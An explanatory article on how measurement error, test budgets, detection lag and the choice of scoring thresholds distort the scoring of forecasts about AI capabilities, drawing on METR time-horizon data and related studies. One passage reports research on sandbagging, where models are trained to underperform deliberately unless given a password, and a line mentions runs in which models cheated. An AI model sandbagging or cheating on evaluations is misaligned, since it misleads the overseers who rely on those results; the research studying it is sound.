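The choice of observations can change which forecasting model scores best. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) scored the same forecasts of extreme heat against two reference datasets. Against one, AI models clearly beat the leading physics-based system. Against the other, the two types were nearly level at moderately extreme temperatures, and the physics-based system did better at the highest ones.

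### Correcting the record

If s and f are known, the formula for q can be solved for the true frequency:

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

A recorded frequency of 49% gives a corrected frequency of (0.49 − 0.05)/0.55, or 80%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply this correction to a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study that compared the rapid test with a more accurate laboratory test, the rapid test found 208 of 221 infections, so s is 94.1%, and gave a false positive for one of 32 people without HIV, so f is 3.1%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the original figure.

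The corrected figure has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so it is little better than a guess. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 people without HIV in the comparison study. If two of them had tested positive instead of one, the same formula would have given a prevalence of −1%. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible result like this means the assumed s and f do not fit the data.

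The correction also magnifies sampling noise, because it divides by s − f. Suppose 10 of 20 forecasts of 80% resolve yes. With s = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the corrected frequency is 82%, but its standard error is 20 percentage points even if s and f are exactly right. As s approaches f, the standard error grows without limit. When they are equal, a positive result is equally likely whether the capability is present or absent, so p cannot be estimated from the results.

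Ferro's error-corrected scores apply the same idea to individual forecasts. In the version of the Brier score that Wessel and colleagues reproduce, a forecast x scores

- (1 − x)² + (1 − s)(1 − 2x)/(s − f) after a recorded yes, and
- x² + f(2x − 1)/(s − f) after a recorded no.

In the running example, a forecast of 80% scores −0.40 after a yes and 0.69 after a no. Individual scores can be negative, but with yeses recorded 49% of the time the average is 0.160, the same average she would expect if the resolver knew the truth. The gap between the two scores is wider than it would be without the correction, by a factor of 1/(s − f), or 1.8, so she needs about 3.3 times as many questions for an equally precise average.

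All of this depends on errors being unrelated to the forecast, which is doubtful for AI. Evaluators look hardest for the capabilities they expect to find, and forecasters often expect the same ones. Suppose that s is 0.9 for capabilities that forecasters rate at 80% and 0.3 for those they rate at 20%. The recorded frequencies are then 73% and 10%. Correcting both with the average s of 0.6 gives 124% and 9%. Pocernich describes a related problem in aviation, where the observations are not a representative sample of the places the forecasts covered.

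The assumption fails in weather forecasting too. Wessel and colleagues therefore sorted forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and estimated error rates for each group. With this correction, the AI models came out ahead with every dataset used. But the adjusted score is no longer proper, so a forecaster could in principle improve her score by misstating her beliefs. Wessel and colleagues also treat the result as unreliable when s − f is below 0.05.

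s and f must also stay the same. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of disease surveillance, notes that the estimator is unbiased in large samples if the test's characteristics are constant. For example, if a group of capabilities has a true frequency of 50% in two successive years and f is 0.05, better testing that raises s from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the recorded frequency from 22.5% to 42.5%. The technology then seems to have advanced, and a forecaster who says 50% both times seems much better calibrated in the second year, although only the testing has improved.

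### Why tests miss AI capabilities

Whether a test has missed a capability depends on the wording of the question. If the question asks whether a system succeeds within ten attempts with a standard prompt, the correct answer after ten failures is no, but if it asks whether the system "can" do the task, those failures may be a miss. In the second case, if the test works properly and somebody reports the result, s is the chance of at least one success, which rises with the number of attempts allowed.

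Often the test itself is faulty. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% when the test software limited its answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), and 81.4% when the researchers raised the limit. Another benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break while reasoning, before it answers, so the software recorded a blank. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. More attempts would not have helped, because each would have been cut off in the same way.

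These were software errors, and a near-zero score from a strong model is an obvious warning sign. A test that works as designed but stops too early is harder to notice. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more computation than the usual tests allow. The models also received summaries of their earlier work when their context windows filled up, and they could submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget.

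| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

So testing at the usual budget misses much of what models can do on two of these benchmarks and very little on the others. The FrontierMath figure is rough, because the study used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. On a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even that budget did not show all they could do.

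Allowing models to submit more than one answer also improved results by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model got feedback from the software on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. Anyone who uses the higher figure has to decide whether that feedback is part of the capability. If users with real problems can't check the answers, as may be the case, some of the extra successes would be false alarms for a question about practical use.

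McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually made better use of large budgets than older ones, solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. A fixed budget can therefore understate what newer models can do by more than it does for older models. In the formula, s may fall as p rises, and a forecaster who correctly predicted rapid progress would then look too optimistic.

More computation does not always reveal more capability, however. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on a model that regularly used up its token budget on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. A much larger budget brought almost no additional successes, even though running out of tokens had suggested that the original budget was too small. The model may have been using tokens without getting closer to a solution. A low score at a small budget therefore does not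 show that a capability is hidden, and evaluators have to raise the budget to find out.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform unless they received a password, and another team tried to identify them. Each of these models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, which showed that it still had the ability. Because the first team trained the models to sandbag, the exercise does not show how often models do so without such training, and the researchers call it an imperfect proxy.

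Underperformance of that size affects the two rules differently. Suppose a model's true success rate is 55% and it lowers its rate to 45%. The outcome changes from yes to no under a threshold rule with a minimum level of 50%, but the chance of a yes stays above 99% under a detection rule with ten attempts. If the model deliberately fails every time, the outcome is no under both rules, however many attempts it gets.

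### Why a no is less final than a yes

Under a detection rule without a fixed budget or deadline, a "no" only means that nobody has succeeded yet. A later team with a better prompt or a larger budget can turn it into a "yes". A "yes" rarely becomes a "no", because further failures cannot undo a success. Somebody would have to show that the success was not genuine, for example because of a grading error or because the model had found the answer online. Results under a threshold rule can change in either direction, since a new measurement may be higher or lower than the last.

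This asymmetry makes missed capabilities less likely but false alarms more likely. Suppose several teams independently test the same system, each with s = 0.6 and f = 0.05, and one positive report is enough for a yes.

| Number of tests | Chance of a yes if present | Chance of a yes if absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 79 points |
| 20 | practically 100% | 64% | 36 points |

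The difference peaks at three tests. After 20 tests, events with a true probability of 20% would have a recorded frequency of 71%, and a calibrated forecaster would look far too cautious. Teams copy one another's methods, so real tests are not independent and both columns would rise more slowly. But a detection rule that accepts any report from anyone will accumulate false detections as long as testing continues. A developer can add to them without any test error, by declaring a capability present because it cannot rule the capability out.

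Requiring a second success reduces false detections but increases missed ones. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky results. If each run had a 5% chance of a false success, five runs would produce at least one 23% of the time, but two or more only 2% of the time. However, a model with a genuine success rate of 20% would pass the two-success test only 26% of the time, compared with 67% if one success were enough.

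### Late detection

A test that eventually finds every capability can still give a wrong "no" at the deadline because of detection lag, the time between a capability's arrival and the first report of it. Suppose a capability has a 50% chance of arriving within 12 months, with the same chance each month if it has not yet arrived, and the first report always comes four months after arrival.

| Deadline | Arrived by the deadline | Reported by the deadline |
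|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 11% |
| 12 months | 50% | 37% |
| 24 months | 75% | 69% |

If the resolver records a no whenever there is no report, the lag reduces sensitivity. At six months the record captures only about 37% of arrivals, and at 24 months about 91%. The same forecaster will therefore look much more overconfident on short-range questions than on long-range ones, even if she understands the technology equally well for both.

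*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how such delays arise. It places dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity, and an AI system's true level on that scale rises over time. Evaluators run tests aimed at different levels and take the highest level they detect as their estimate of the true level. This applies a detection rule to a whole scale, since one positive result at a high level sets the estimate.

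A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are around level y. The estimate falls at or below some level only if every test between that level and the true one misses. If r has the same value k everywhere, the probability that the tests miss everything across a gap of size d is

exp(−k·d).

On average, the estimate is about 1/k levels below the true level, which is half a level when k = 2 and two levels when k = 0.5.

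Bova and colleagues then ask how soon evaluators notice that a system has crossed a danger threshold at level 5, on a scale that ends at 10. The true level rises by one at each time step. Evaluators notice after an average of 0.5 steps with the more sensitive tests and 1.5 steps with the less sensitive ones. With the less sensitive tests, the chance that they never notice is just under 10%. The formula gives exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%, for this chance.

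Real test suites run out of hard tests, so the next version lowers sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6. This biases the estimate, which falls further and further behind the true level once systems pass level 6. It also delays detection, which becomes a serious problem when evaluators test heavily below the threshold but hardly at all above it. With the weaker tests, the chance of never detecting the crossing rises from under 10% to 40%, and it exceeds 80% if the danger threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range.

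The average lag does not reflect this deterioration. In the weaker suite it falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when the hard tests are gone, because the average covers only detected crossings and leaves out those that would have taken longest to find. Estimates of real detection lags based on a list of published AI capabilities will be too low for the same reason, since the list omits capabilities that nobody has found.

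The model is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations. Bova and colleagues say that r(y) is difficult to infer from real evaluations and that their strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The assumption of no false alarms matters most here because it means the estimate can never fall. Real capabilities also do not line up on one scale, and a system may be good at hacking but poor at biology. Still, the model separates how long detection usually takes from how often a capability is never detected, and a forecaster needs both quantities.

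### Scoring an event that nobody has seen

If a capability has not arrived by 2027, a forecast that it will arrive by 2030 is still unresolved. The difficulty is to score what can be scored without counting such forecasts as wrong.

When a forecaster gives probabilities for several dates, each date can be scored as a separate question. Suppose she gives task X a 20% chance of arriving within one year, 40% within two, 60% within three and 80% within four. After two years, nobody has seen it. Her first two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16, and the other two remain open. If task X arrives in the third year, the last two forecasts will have scores of 0.16 and 0.04. If it has not arrived after four years, their scores will be 0.36 and 0.64.

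Adding up the scores for every possible date up to a cut-off gives a partial CRPS. Wessel and colleagues use a score of this type, the threshold-weighted CRPS, to count only forecasts of high temperatures. The same method can restrict scoring to dates that have passed. The score remains proper as long as the scorers choose the cut-off in advance. If they choose it because a capability has just arrived, they favour whoever expected it soonest.

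Dropping the unresolved questions causes a different error. Suppose 100 capabilities each have a 50% chance of arriving within four years, spread evenly over the period. After one year, about 12 questions have resolved yes, and none can have resolved no. Someone who scores only the resolved questions would compare a forecast of 50% with an observed frequency of 100%. Scorers can avoid this by including each question only after its deadline has passed, even if it resolved earlier.

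If reports can arrive late, the outcome may still be unknown at the deadline. When the question is about the capability itself, scorers can wait for a fixed period, say six months, and treat the outcome as provisional until then. They could also use the corrected Brier score, with s set to the share of capabilities that are normally reported within the waiting period. This share grows with time, so each further month without a report is stronger evidence that the capability was absent at the deadline. The share is hard to estimate, for the same reason that Bova and colleagues' average lag was misleading. If the question is only whether a public report appeared by the deadline, the resolver can score it immediately, because a later report would not change the answer.

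### An alarm tested on runs where the capability never arrives

Researchers can measure s and f directly only in cases where they know whether the capability is present. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, created such cases by training very small language models, some of which could not acquire the capability.

The capability was induction, which means recognizing a passage that appeared earlier and predicting that it will continue in the same way. Models tend to acquire it suddenly during training. Before they do, one of their attention heads (the components that draw on earlier text) learns to attend to the preceding token. Howe's alarm goes off when this attention reaches a set strength. Induction counts as acquired when the model's advantage in predicting repeated text reaches a minimum level in two consecutive checks.

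Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting point. All of them acquired induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came first every time, with a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on the model's overall prediction error had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning. A high correlation therefore does not show that an alarm is early enough to be useful.

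Fifteen of the runs were used to set a range of 300 steps for the predicted arrival, intended to contain the actual arrival 90% of the time. It did so in all 15 other runs.

Howe also trained 18 models in which induction could not develop. Most learned from text with no repeated passages, and a few had only one layer, which is too few for induction. The alarm did not sound for any of them. By the detection formula, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15% after zero false alarms in 18 runs. If a capability has a 5% chance of arriving, an alarm that never misses it but has a 15% false-alarm rate would be wrong about three out of four times it sounded.

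Howe then ran blind tests, fixing and publishing the alarm and the predicted range before training new models. The range contained the arrival in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language, which matched the intended 90%.

The method failed in two later experiments. In the first, Howe designed a language in which looking at the preceding token was useful in itself. The alarm then went off in all ten models that could not learn induction, so its false-alarm rate rose from at most about 15% to at least 74%. An alarm that also required early signs of the behaviour itself made no errors on the same ten runs. In the second experiment, halving either the learning rate (how fast the model adjusts) or the batch size (how much text it sees per step) more than doubled the delay between alarm and arrival. Howe replaced the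 fixed delay with a ratio, which predicts arrival at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounds. This rule passed its own blind test, but the test included only five runs.

The first failure also shows how the correction formula can go wrong. The value of f from the first 18 runs would have been badly wrong for the new language, even though the models and the capability were of the same kind.

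Howe counts runs that ended too early separately from runs in which induction was impossible. An alarm in a run that ended early may be correct, since the capability might have arrived with more training. Counting that alarm as false would be the same mistake as scoring a forecast for 2030 as wrong in 2027.

The specific numbers carry over poorly to frontier models. The main experiments used two-layer networks, and everything ran on one consumer graphics card. Induction is also unusually well understood, whereas researchers know of no comparable early sign for most capabilities that worry people. A frontier developer usually has only one training run of each model, and no run in which it deliberately blocked the capability. Howe also examined public training records for seven series of larger models, with up to about a billion parameters, and the early sign appeared before induction in all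 seven. But the five series from one family all acquired induction after the same amount of text, so they could not show whether the alarm predicts differences between runs.

The outcomes Howe forecast were also easier to check than those most AI forecasters are asked about. Howe could test each model for induction every few steps, and the test left little doubt about the answer. Outsiders see a finished product, often months after training, and have to judge it from tests of unknown sensitivity. Building cases with a known answer could transfer more readily. Password-locked models provide such cases for missed capabilities, and models trained without the necessary data could provide them for false alarms. Howe suggests that a collection of runs blocked in this way would be the most useful thing for frontier laboratories to adopt.

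## What the choice of a minimum level does to calibration

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster's score under a threshold rule depends on the minimum level, τ. The same beliefs about a benchmark can produce an excellent score at one level and a poor score at another.

### One forecast at three levels

Suppose a forecaster predicts a benchmark's best score at the end of the year using a normal distribution with a median of 62% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A second forecaster uses the same spread with a median of 80%. The actual result is 82%. The first median and the result are close to those of a real 2025 forecast for the hacking benchmark Cybench, but the spread is invented.

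| Minimum level | Outcome | Stated probability, median 62 | Brier score | Stated probability, median 80 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | yes | 57% | 0.19 | 95% | 0.002 |
| 75 | yes | 14% | 0.74 | 66% | 0.11 |
| 90 | no | 1% | 0.0001 | 20% | 0.04 |

At a level of 60, the first forecaster does slightly better than someone who answers 50% to everything. At 75 she looks badly wrong, and at 90 she looks nearly perfect. Her score at 90 is about 400 times better than that of the second forecaster, whose median was only two points from the result.

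The Brier score is proper at each of these levels, but forecasts that are too low always score well at levels no system reaches, and forecasts that are too high score well at levels every system passes. If a survey sets all its levels far above the current records, people who underestimate progress can look well calibrated for years.

### Scoring every level at once

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids picking one level by adding up the Brier scores for all of them:

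CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

F(z) is the stated probability that the result is at or below z. 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the actual result y is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared difference between them is the Brier score for forecasting whether the result will exceed z.

Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019) note in *Isotonic Distributional Regression* that the CRPS has the same unit as the quantity being forecast. It equals the absolute error if the forecaster names a single value with certainty.

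The first forecaster's CRPS is about 13.7 points and the second's is 2.9. Of the 13.7 points, 12.3 come from levels between 62 and 82, where she wrongly thought success unlikely. Levels above 82 contribute less than 0.01. If she had named 62 with certainty, her score would have been 20, so admitting uncertainty improved it. A standard deviation of 20 instead of 12 would have lowered her CRPS to 12.0 but worsened her Brier scores at 60 and 90.

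One result says little about calibration. Henzi and colleagues define a version of calibration that covers all levels, which they call threshold calibration:

P(Y ≤ y | F(y)) = F(y) for every level y.

We can check calibration by choosing a level and gathering the cases in which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of exceeding it. The result should exceed the level in 30% of those cases, and the same must hold for every other probability and level.

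A forecaster can be well calibrated at one minimum level and poorly calibrated at another. Suppose she gives the same forecast for each of 100 benchmarks, a median of 62 with a standard deviation of 6, and the results have a median of 62 and a standard deviation of 12. She gives each benchmark a 50% chance of reaching 62, and about 50 do. She gives each a 2% chance of reaching 74, and about 16 do. Questions set only at her median would not show that her range is too narrow.

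Many forecasters give percentiles instead of probabilities for fixed levels. Percentiles can be tested for quantile calibration, which requires that among cases with the same stated 80th percentile, 80% of results fall at or below it. According to *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), this condition is closely related to calibration at fixed levels but generally not equivalent, so calibrated percentiles do not guarantee calibrated probabilities. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes a stronger condition that implies both. Among cases with the same stated distribution, the results must match that entire distribution.

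Asking about more levels of the same benchmark does not add much evidence, because one result settles them all.

### A case where the two scores disagree

Scoring forecasts at one level rather than at all levels can reverse a conclusion about who forecasts well. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared about 30 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, as forecasters. They calculated the rank correlation between the models' forecasting accuracy and their capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

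Their main test used a strategy game played between AI systems. The researchers stopped each game, gave the models a written report on it and asked them to forecast quantities such as population and treasury at up to seven later points. On yes-or-no questions scored by Brier, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. On matching questions that asked for the quantities themselves, scored by CRPS, the correlation fell from +0.67 at the shortest range to −0.42 at the longest. The 95% interval for the longest-range correlation is wide, from −0.72 to −0.02.

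Other data gave similar results at long range:

| Forecast quantity | Correlation between capability and CRPS accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| Simulated steady growth followed by a crash | +0.61 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 |

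The negative correlations appeared where growth was faster than linear and could suddenly stop. More capable models recognised the growth and raised their upper estimates, which made their scores much worse when it stopped. The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Merrill and colleagues chose them knowing that the growth had stopped. The measles data are better evidence, since they include every usable season.

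To check whether the type of question was responsible, Merrill and colleagues calculated both scores from the same forecasts. For the four game quantities that often decline, they set the level at the median outcome across 55 games and used each model's forecast to find the probability it gave to an outcome above that level. The correlation was +0.50 for Brier and −0.51 for CRPS.

Merrill and colleagues also scored the measles forecasts at nine levels, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. For forecasts made 16 weeks ahead, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine levels but worse CRPS. They conclude that the scoring rule causes this reversal, whichever level one picks. But the CRPS is the sum of Brier scores over all levels, so the more capable models must have had worse Brier scores at some other levels, most likely above the 90th percentile, the highest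 level tested.

Suppose there turn out to be 100 cases. A cautious forecaster was certain there would be 30, while a bold one gave a 90% chance of exactly 100 and a 10% chance of 10,000. At a minimum level of 50, the bold forecaster is right and the cautious one is completely wrong. At a level of 1,000, the bold forecaster loses only 0.01. But the same loss applies at all 9,900 levels between 100 and 10,000, and adding it up gives the bold forecaster a CRPS of 99, which is worse than the cautious forecaster's 70.

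Real errors can be far larger than this. Claude Opus 4.6's median forecasts for one Brazilian hyperinflation were about seven million times too high. Averages that include such errors are a poor guide to ordinary cases. The more capable models' stated 90th percentiles were better calibrated, because most models set theirs much too low. Whether the more capable models are worse forecasters therefore depends on how much harm an overestimate does. Someone who must decide whether cases will exceed 500 would probably prefer their forecasts, while someone who orders supplies in proportion to the forecast might not.

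The study did not cover forecasts of AI progress, but AI time horizons have also grown exponentially. If that trend changed, forecasts scored in hours could show the same reversal.

### The required success rate is also a minimum level

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) with a success rate of 50%. A question such as "Will any model reach a time horizon of eight hours?" has two minimum levels, the eight hours and the success rate, and people often leave out the second.

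METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March post on its modelling assumptions. It amounts to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls. Solving for t gives the time horizon at any success rate p:

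time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.58, which gives the last two rows of the table.

| Required success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

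The 99% figure is only an extrapolation. METR explains on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Suppose a forecaster gave a 90% chance that a model would have a time horizon of at least an hour by the end of 2025. If the forecast is scored using Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score is 0.01 when the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate and 0.81 when it is measured at 80%. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. If both double every four months, the 80% horizon will take about 14 months to reach the current 50% figure. If they double every seven months, it will take two years.

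A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can reliably succeed on some two-hour tasks and reliably fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast about one named two-hour task therefore depends mostly on which task it is.

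### When the tasks run out

To measure a time horizon, evaluators need tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. METR's set had about 230 tasks in early 2026, and none took people more than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, completed some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this made it difficult to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours.

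With so few hard tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the curve and on results for easy tasks. When METR replaced all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the performance was strictly better. The curve is based on the assumption that a model almost never fails very short tasks, so a few such failures flatten it and raise the 50% horizon. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. A question with a minimum level of ten hours would have resolved yes with METR's published estimate and no with either of these two other defensible calculations.

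*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits the author's January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 contains all three figures, so a measurement that noisy could not settle whether a model had reached any of them. In May, METR added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

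METR published new results on 20 November in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and a resolver would also need the success rate and the interval.

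Cotra's percentiles imply probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20% that the 50% horizon will reach 15, 24 and 40 hours. If the measured horizon were 45 hours at the end of the year, her Brier scores for those three levels would be 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64.

A nearly exhausted set of tasks can still show whether a model has reached a low minimum level. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well the model does without first writing out its reasoning, and could only place its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. That range is enough to show that the model passed the team's earlier median prediction of 7 minutes by 2028 well ahead of time, but not whether it has reached the 30 minutes they predicted by the end of the decade.

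### Measurement noise and revised benchmarks

Measurement noise matters most when the true value is close to the minimum level. If a model's true score is 74%, the minimum level is 75% and the measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the measured score will reach the level 37% of the time. If the true score is 60%, the measured score will almost never reach it.

If the minimum level is 75%, a forecaster who gave an 80% chance of reaching it gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the measured score is 75% and 0.64 if it is 74%. Her CRPS is much less sensitive, because a one-point change in the measured score changes her CRPS by at most one point.

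Questions about the best score by any model add a further bias. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 72%. With the same standard error, each has a 16% chance of reaching 75%, so the chance that at least one does is 82%. A threshold rule applied to the best of many noisy results therefore works much like a detection rule. Repeating the measurement helps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checks showed that their gains were random noise.

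Noise can also bias the results. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR has therefore probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that look longest, which raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One correction would lower these horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The same noise tends to make 80% horizons too short. How evaluators count runs in which the model cheated can also change the estimates.

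A benchmark's owners may also correct it while a forecast is open, which can change how hard the minimum level is to reach even though the number in the question stays the same. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have wrong answer keys, so no correct solution to them gets credit. A model that solves 72 of the other 90 tasks scores 72%. If the owners remove the broken tasks, it scores 72 out of 90, or 80%, and passes a minimum level of 75% without having improved.

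METR revised its time horizon estimates twice within two months of Cotra's forecast. In late January, METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but a change within the interval can still reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes, which would change the answer from no to yes if the minimum level were five hours. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14 and a half hours to 12.

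Revisions to the tasks can change the trend as well as individual results. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, reports that METR estimated much faster progress after removing flawed tasks and adding longer ones. The commentary puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A forecaster who extrapolated the old trend could therefore be wrong partly because the tasks had changed.

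### Do capabilities arrive suddenly?

An all-or-nothing metric can make steady progress look like a jump. Berti and colleagues describe a well-known example in their survey of emergent abilities. In one series of models, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If each answer had three digits and errors in the digits were independent, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of each figure.

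| Parameters | Whole answer right | Each digit right (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Accuracy on whole answers rose by about 6 points per doubling in size between the first two models and by about 19 points per doubling between the last two, which looks like acceleration. The implied accuracy per digit rose by 19 points and then by 13 points per doubling, so by that measure progress slowed slightly.

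In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a general version of this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. When they rescored arithmetic answers by the number of corrections needed, which gives partial credit, the jumps mostly turned into smooth curves.

Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can reward bad arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Some tasks had also shown jumps under partial-credit metrics before 2023. Du and colleagues later found that jumps on two large sets of exam questions persisted when they scored the models' probabilities with the Brier score. Sun and Wang, however, analysed thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any benchmark.

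According to the survey, work by Zhao and colleagues (2026) may reconcile some of these results. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point. Near a critical size, the models split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The chance of succeeding rose smoothly with size, but any single run could look like a sudden jump. The evidence comes from small or partly retrained models, so it may not apply to frontier systems.

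If it does carry over, the exact minimum level may matter less than usual. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a new model has a 30% chance of scoring about 80% on a task and a 70% chance of scoring about 10%. Her probability that the model reaches the minimum level is then close to 30% whether that level is 30%, 50% or 70%. By contrast, with the bell curve from the start of this section, raising the level from 60 to 75 cut the probability from 57% to 14%.

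### Would continuous scores solve the problem?

Scoring the whole distribution prevents a question writer from making a forecaster look good or bad through the choice of one level, but someone still has to choose the scale. In the example with 100 cases, the bold forecaster had a worse CRPS than the cautious one, 99 against 70. If the scorer measures cases in powers of ten, so that 100 becomes 2 and 10,000 becomes 4, the bold forecaster does better, with 0.02 against 0.52. The CRPS is proper on either scale, but a logarithmic scale gives much less weight to very high levels. The same choice arises for time horizons, which a scorer can measure in hours or in doublings.

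A continuous score also cannot make a benchmark relevant. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are scored automatically and rarely punish mistakes, unlike most real work. METR itself reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November tests had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

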